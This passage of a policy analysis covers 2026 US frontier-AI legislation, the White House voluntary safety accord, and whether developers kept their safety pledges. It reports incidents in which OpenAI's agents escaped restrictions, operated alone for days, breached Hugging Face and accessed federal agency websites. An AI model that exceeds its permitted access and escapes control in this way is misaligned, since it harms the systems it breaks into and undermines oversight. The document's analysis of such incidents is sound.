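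In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people used AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would be able to enforce the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

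Developers would now accept binding federal duties, rather than voluntary ones, in exchange for relief from binding state duties. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those who criticised its preemption clause.

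Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while a ceiling overrides them. As a ceiling, the draft's 15-day rule, for example, would override New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze in court to get state measures struck down.

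Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers. Each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
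| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, measured over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, measured over three years | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

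The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain criminal acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Developers that break the transparency, audit or assessment rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

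The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI's blueprint had not given CAISI the power to stop a release, and neither had the state laws.

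As introduced, the FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. The clause was narrower than the June draft's three-year freeze on all laws about model development, but the summary mentions no such time limit.

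Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won majorities in Congress in the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

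On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws less protective than itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The change removed much of what the industry wanted from the deal. Under a floor, a developer would take on the federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. The election probably contributed to the change, since Democrats no longer needed to accept a ceiling to get a bill through the House. Trahan had also been under pressure over preemption since June.

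### The case for one standard, and the replies

CCIA, the technology trade group that had opposed SB 1047, has made a large part of the public case for a single national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued on 1 December that companies need requirements they can follow in all 50 states. He pointed to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect or keep to do so. States might also define AI products differently. He said small businesses would struggle most, and some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

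The age-verification example shows that state rules can conflict, but Schruers' arguments are weaker for frontier safety laws. The main duties in California's law fall only on the largest developers, so a small business would rarely have to comply with them. The main frontier laws also resemble one another. OpenAI's blueprint described them as sharing common requirements and aligning with international approaches, and Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states were "aligning on AI safeguards". If so, the current burden of having several laws is probably modest, and the better argument for preemption is that other states may later pass laws that conflict.

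CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed around $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which that year's analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The FRONTIER Act's original clause would have displaced only a small group of laws about the largest developers, so the estimate is of little use for valuing that clause.

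Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, answered that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections, and that courts could then apply the ordinary preemption rules where a state law directly conflicted with a federal one. He had written a year earlier that there was no evidence AI companies could not comply with existing state laws.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he wanted states to keep control of issues such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, and he opposed even a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

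A federal floor would address much of this criticism, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state might require faster incident reports than federal law does but weaker audits. Unless Congress specified how to compare the two laws, courts would have to decide whether to judge the state law as a whole or one duty at a time.

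## Did the September 2026 White House accord stand in for legislation?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given a federal board power to set safety standards for frontier developers. This timing makes it easier than usual to check whether the accord took the place of the bill.

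### What the companies signed

The signing followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. In July, OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had just disclosed that they had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express. The day before the meeting, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests.

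Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had joined the 2023 commitments. The one-page text describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full:

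- Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

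The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump told reporters that they were "really going to be policing each other", but the text provides for no other dealings between the companies and otherwise leaves each one to police itself.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review noted that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

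Sanger thought the accord went further than Biden's in one respect, because the companies had committed to embedding outside experts in their development process. Amodei had promised this earlier in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then did the same. But the accord mentions only an "external auditor or evaluator", who might visit once a year.

Near the end of the accord, the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In the corresponding 2023 clause, companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which implied that a law was coming. The 2026 wording is weaker because it presents a law only as a possibility. The signatories added that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

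### The bill that Cruz blocked

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committees and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, also Democrats, spoke in support of the bill.

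The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms, which differ from the accord's on nearly every point.

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | Each company, with shared best practices to follow | The AI Safety Board |
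| Who checks a model | Company staff and an outside auditor or evaluator | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| Reporting of incidents | Only inside the company | To government within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger |
| If a company falls short | No penalty | The board's standards would be enforceable |

Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible". Two weeks earlier, he had told Reuters that he thought Congress could pass only a set of safety protocols by the end of the year, and suggested Britain's as a template. In the interview, which The Straits Times published as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismissed talk of human extinction but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank or a hospital.

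### The reasons politicians gave

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill would give too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standards to also address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He spoke of the race with China and said Congress should not legislate hastily. In Roll Call's account, he did not mention the accord or say that the companies were already doing enough.

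Cruz said he was still working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Warner had called that bill well-intentioned but thought much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the accord after attending the lunch, praising the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but did not promise a bill. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

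Johnson came closer to using a pledge in place of a law than anyone had in the contests of 2023 and 2024, and as speaker he had considerable control over which bills reached a vote. He talked about the companies' controls when he could have described the law he wanted, though he did not say outright that the accord made legislation unnecessary.

Schatz rejected self-regulation altogether. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or maximise the value of their shares. Anthropic planned to go public as early as November.

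Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, took a position between these two. He described convening the industry as a way to start a process in which companies would work out what "self-imposed regs" they could operate within, perhaps with some form of certification. He also expected state legislatures to learn from it. Tillis treated industry rules as an early step towards a legislative plan, whereas Johnson, a fellow Republican speaking on the same day, offered the accord in place of one.

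### Did the accord cause the bill to fail?

The timing counts against the idea that the accord stood in for legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which Semafor published that morning, several hours before the lunch, reported that negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz told Semafor that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. He then objected to Warner's bill on the Senate floor, and the White House released the text of the accord later that day.

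The order of events is not conclusive, because politicians knew about the accord before the public did. Johnson was already describing its contents when he left the lunch, and the meeting was not secret. Cruz could have expected some industry promise when he objected. But he had been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, so he had reason to oppose Warner's bill anyway.

A similar bill had failed two weeks earlier, before the accord. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch". According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended mandate could affect everything from search engines to medical software. Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead,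 which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Kennedy's bill failed as Warner's did, even though he belonged to the majority party and his bill would have left the companies in charge of the switch. Any one senator can block a unanimous consent request, and senators often make such requests to force opponents to object in public rather than because they expect to win.

Republican leaders had been unenthusiastic about AI legislation for weeks. Johnson said on 13 September that it could not be rushed, and the next day Trump mocked executives who were asking for regulation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. The day before the accord, Johnson told Fox Business Network that the country did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI because doing so would make it lose the race to China. His remarks after the lunch therefore gave a new reason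 for a position he already held.

Even if Cruz had stayed silent, Warner's bill could not have become law before the election, because the House was in recess until November and Trump opposed curbs on the industry. The accord is therefore very unlikely to have changed the outcome in September.

The weaker claim that the prospect of the accord helped delay a bill is harder to dismiss. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week, but they had not done so by the 29th. If Republican negotiators learned during those weeks that the companies were preparing a promise, they may have felt less need to compromise. However, Cruz said only that the two sides did not yet agree on the text, and Trump's public hostility to regulation would explain a loss of momentum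 just as well. Emails or testimony from the negotiators could settle the question, but none has become public.

The accord could also have stood in for legislation more slowly, by reducing the pressure on Congress to act when it returned in November. But the sponsors still wanted legislation. Two days after the signing, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, or sooner if there was a catastrophe.

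### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism was about who would decide what counts as safe. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord let companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to Nautilus, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" for a similar reason and noted that it set no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance, pointed out that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them.

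Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, summarised the accord as an agreement by the companies not to be regulated, not to give the public a voice, and to be trusted. The first part is unfair, since the signatories accepted that a law might one day make sense. He was more accurate in complaining that the accord contains nothing about the pace of development. Amodei had called earlier that month for slower development of the most powerful models, and Altman and Musk had agreed with him, before they and their colleagues drew up the accord with Trump.

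Advocacy groups had rejected this kind of arrangement before the accord. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but wrote that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and minimum federal standards.

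The libertarian Cato Institute was more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for the accord is flexibility. A detailed statute could be out of date within a year, while a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them would probably last much longer. The National Law Review made this point, but it also observed that Congress could write such a duty into law and leave the technical details to companies and evaluators. California's SB 53 already works roughly this way. Flexibility is therefore a reason to avoid prescriptive rules, whether voluntary or binding, but it does little to show that a voluntary commitment is better than a law.

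### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

Another defence of voluntary promises is that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce them indirectly. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it may be breaking the law, even if it was never required to adopt the practice. Brandie Nonnecke argued in 2023 that the first White House commitments would help the FTC in this way.

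The FTC has a precedent for treating a false claim about following a voluntary code as a legal violation. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, roughly four hours of its revenue that year, to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, the voluntary privacy group that shrank once the threat of an American privacy law had faded. But the FTC could fine Google only because the company was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. For a first offence the agency can usually do little more than order a company to stop, and fine it if it breaks the order.

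To bring a similar case under the accord, the FTC would first have to show that a company had made a factual claim or a promise, which the accord's wording makes difficult. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies wrote that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words, according to the former official, because nobody can prove them false. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only for the companies' regular meetings.

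That criticism goes slightly too far, because the accord's last sentence reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Signatories have also made bolder claims elsewhere. Zuckerberg posted that the heads of all the big American labs had "committed to implementing robust internal controls" and to several rounds of auditing, and that the public should find this reassuring (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). A regulator could more easily present that post as a claim meant to influence customers.

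The FTC would then have to prove the claim misleading. This would be practical for two of the four layers, the outside auditor and the independent board committee, because a company either has them or does not. But the accord sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor in 2027 could reply that it was still looking for one. Proving that controls were not "robust" would be far harder, and a company that hired a lenient auditor would have kept its word.

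Finally, the commission would have to want to bring the case. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025, and accusing a company of breaking an accord he had signed would be embarrassing for his own appointees. State attorneys general may be a more serious threat. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many allow fines for a first offence.

Consumer protection law gives some legal weight to the accord, mainly to its most concrete parts. But regulators can use that law to punish a company only for being dishonest about its safety work, and a company could avoid that risk by promising less or publicly withdrawing. Neither the FTC nor a state could use the accord to demand access to a model before release, which Warner's board could have done.

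### After the midterms

The industry did not expect the accord to protect it for long. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

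The accord evidently did not satisfy the public. In an October survey cited by The National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Without a matching survey from before the signing, we can't tell whether the accord reduced that figure.

The accord also did not satisfy the Democrats who were about to take over the committees. Maria Cantwell, in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a law. They include enforceable safety standards written by NIST and independent audits before a model's release. She also wants to require companies to report incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, circulated a separate draft that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The draft would not override state law.

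Cantwell's audit proposal overlaps with the accord's third layer, so the companies will find it harder to argue that outside audits are unworkable. This is a small sign that the pledge is preparing the way for a law. But Cantwell could have got the idea without the accord, since Illinois had already made annual audits compulsory and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally.

Some of the Democrats' first steps also relied on voluntary cooperation. Their committee leaders in the House asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than any in Warner's bill, but the committee leaders are in the minority until January and cannot issue subpoenas before then. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into the causes of serious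 AI failures.

Passing a law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against him.

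Democrats are also divided. Some favour NIST standards, while others would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as banks do. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first, and thinks a comprehensive law may not be possible without a major AI incident. It also suggests that the election defeat could make Republicans more willing to compromise.

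If Congress passes nothing in 2027, these obstacles will be a bigger reason than the accord. The accord could still have a small effect, for instance if Trump cites it in a veto message or a few wavering Republican senators use it as a reason to vote no.

States face fewer obstacles than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, increased their governorships to 30, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general could test the companies' safety claims under state consumer law without waiting for Congress.

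By early December, there was little public sign that the signatories had changed anything because of the accord. This is weak evidence of inaction, since the companies did not promise to publish their audits or announce their committees. Some could also claim to comply without doing anything new. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. A developer covered by the Illinois law will have to hire an outside auditor anyway, so hiring one will not show that the accord worked.

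## Did developers keep their pledges when the threat of law receded?

As in the worked example, if developers make pledges mainly to hold off a law, they have less reason to keep them once the law becomes unlikely. A developer with another motive, such as fear of an accident, should keep its pledges regardless of how likely a law is.

The change of administration in January 2025 provides a rough test. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and Republican leaders in Congress put more effort into overriding state AI laws than into writing a federal one. If companies made their pledges to forestall binding regulation, they should have done less to keep them after that month.

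### The record at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues measured in the most detail how well companies kept the White House commitments. They used evidence published up to 31 December 2024, so their scores show where companies stood before the change. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledge, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

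The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar marks | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
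| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for problems such as climate change | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because half the companies had no audio or image models to watermark, and most of those companies received full points anyway. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. The paper gives two averages for model-weight security because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another.

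Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, although just one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A zero for weight security could mean that a company was careless or that it sensibly kept its defences secret. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed what a company did.

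The evidence for later years is patchier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks developers by how much they disclose, and six companies appear in its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second. A company can rise just because others disclose less. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same federal politics, so a weaker threat of federal law can't by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions.

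### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The sixteen original Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around that time, includes frameworks from ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

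Six of the ten (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published their frameworks in February 2025, just after the US federal government had dropped its own reporting requirement. This counts against the simplest form of the theory that developers adopted frameworks to forestall regulation. But the companies had promised Britain and South Korea that they would publish, and missing a public deadline would have been embarrassing regardless of US policy. xAI met the deadline with only a draft, which it said it would replace within three months but replaced after six.

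Some companies did little to meet the deadline. OpenAI (2025), in a progress report of 7 February, cited the Preparedness Framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it signed in Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the frameworks by their content and found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published documents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

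Most companies that missed the deadline did not catch up. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, only one more than on its earlier list. The newcomer was Nvidia, which had joined the pledge after Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers. A company could evidently ignore the pledge for more than a year without serious consequences.

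### Google's late safety report

In March 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They said the company had broken its Seoul promise to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also complained that Google had refused to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

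Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have prevented the company from releasing a preview first and reporting on it later.

The delay also seems inconsistent with the White House commitments. These covered only models more powerful than any already released, and Google had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) concluded that the pledge almost certainly applied. At the end of 2024, Google had met 86% of Wang and colleagues' indicators on public reporting, so the late report looks like a lapse from a fairly good record.

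Other developers also disclosed less that spring. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first one, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". OpenAI probably complied with the letter of the White House pledge, since it already had stronger models on the market. None of these cases shows that the companies were responding to politics, since they may have been rushing to release products.

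### OpenAI's provision about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for such an adjustment. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

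This provision resembles the winning strategy in Han and colleagues' race model, though it is more cautious because OpenAI would still have to take more care than a careless rival. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and one careless competitor is enough to trigger the provision.

The revision also moved persuasion, such as the use of AI in influence campaigns, from the framework to other company policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. The framework still required adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability.

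OpenAI also interprets these rules itself. In February 2026, safety experts said it had broken them by leaving out safeguards against misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they had reportedly operated on their own for days. Fortune (2026) said this seemed to meet the standard OpenAI had described.

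### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known promise to pause training was in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. As quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, including in response to less careful rivals, but outsiders widely understood the promise as firm. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

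Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The other reasons were "an anti-regulatory political climate" and safety requirements that were "very hard to meet unilaterally". Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

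Anthropic pointed to the lack of regulation, writing that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly" and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". When it first wrote the policy, it had hoped governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable. An Anthropic executive also cited competition, telling TIME in an interview quoted by Semafor that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

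This is the most direct evidence that a pledge weakened because regulation had not arrived, and it comes from the company that made the pledge. But Anthropic's explanation is almost the reverse of the forestalling theory, in which a company relaxes its pledge because a law no longer threatens it. Anthropic says it gave up a burdensome promise because no law required its rivals to do the same. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 five months earlier gives this explanation some support. Still, a company explaining a retreat has every reason to choose a flattering account, and Anthropic did not need a law to keep its own promise.

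The retreat was limited in that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. The company recast some future safeguards, such as stronger security for model weights, as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, to have outside experts review them in some circumstances, and to set goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The new policy requires more disclosure but no longer commits the company to stop.

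The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios cautions in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters more for the index's grades than for its finding about pauses, which readers can check against the companies' own documents.

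### The training pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, six months after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company was at least partly keeping a promise it had made in April 2025.

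OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing model releases. These delays probably cost the company a good deal, and no regulator had ordered them. OpenAI acted alone, even though the Future of Life Institute had described OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent support for a slowdown as conditional on many companies in several countries stopping together.

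Still, the August pause came after OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. A company in that position has strong reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits or a second breach. The threat of federal law was growing again by September, when senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, so the forestalling theory can also explain the pauses.

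### Why the test is imperfect

The threat of law fell only at the federal level. California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for similar purposes. The Future of Life Institute noted that five large developers had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The frameworks of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that companies kept voluntary promises for their own reasons.

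State law may have discouraged firm promises, since SB 53's penalties give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Anthropic did not cite this as a reason for removing its pause commitment, and its separate compliance document may have reduced the risk of penalties.

Competition also increased as the threat of federal law receded. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled some of the best American ones, on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked the executive order. Either competition or the reduced threat of law could therefore explain why a developer weakened a pledge after that date.

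| Promise | What happened after January 2025 | Required by law? | Cost if rivals don't do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most of the largest American developers published or expanded one | Yes, in California from 2026 | Low |
| Report on each new model at release | Google was late and Meta's report was thin in spring 2025 | Not until 2026, in California | Low, unless the report delays the release |
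| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Four leading developers weakened or dropped the promise | No | High |

Companies kept the promise that was easy to keep and required by law, but retreated from the one that was demanding and purely voluntary. This fits the forestalling theory, but it also fits developers that sincerely wanted to be careful and were unwilling to fall behind to do so. Reporting on new models is a slightly better test, because in spring 2025 it took fairly little effort and no American law required it. Companies still became lax about it, which suggests that legal pressure matters for more than the most demanding promises. But waiting for an unfinished report can delay a launch by weeks, and Google may have judged that too long.

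## What did developers say the pledges were for, and do other explanations fit better?

A company trying to avoid a law might keep and drop much the same promises as one trying to be careful without falling behind. Another way to judge motive is to look at what people said when they designed the first frontier safety frameworks. In the weeks before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, these designers argued publicly with critics who shared their fears about AI but thought the frameworks would help companies escape regulation.

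### The prototype argument

Frontier safety frameworks began as "responsible scaling policies", the name Anthropic still uses for its own. The idea came largely from outside the companies. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed it with METR (called ARC Evals at the time), and they pitched it to developers.

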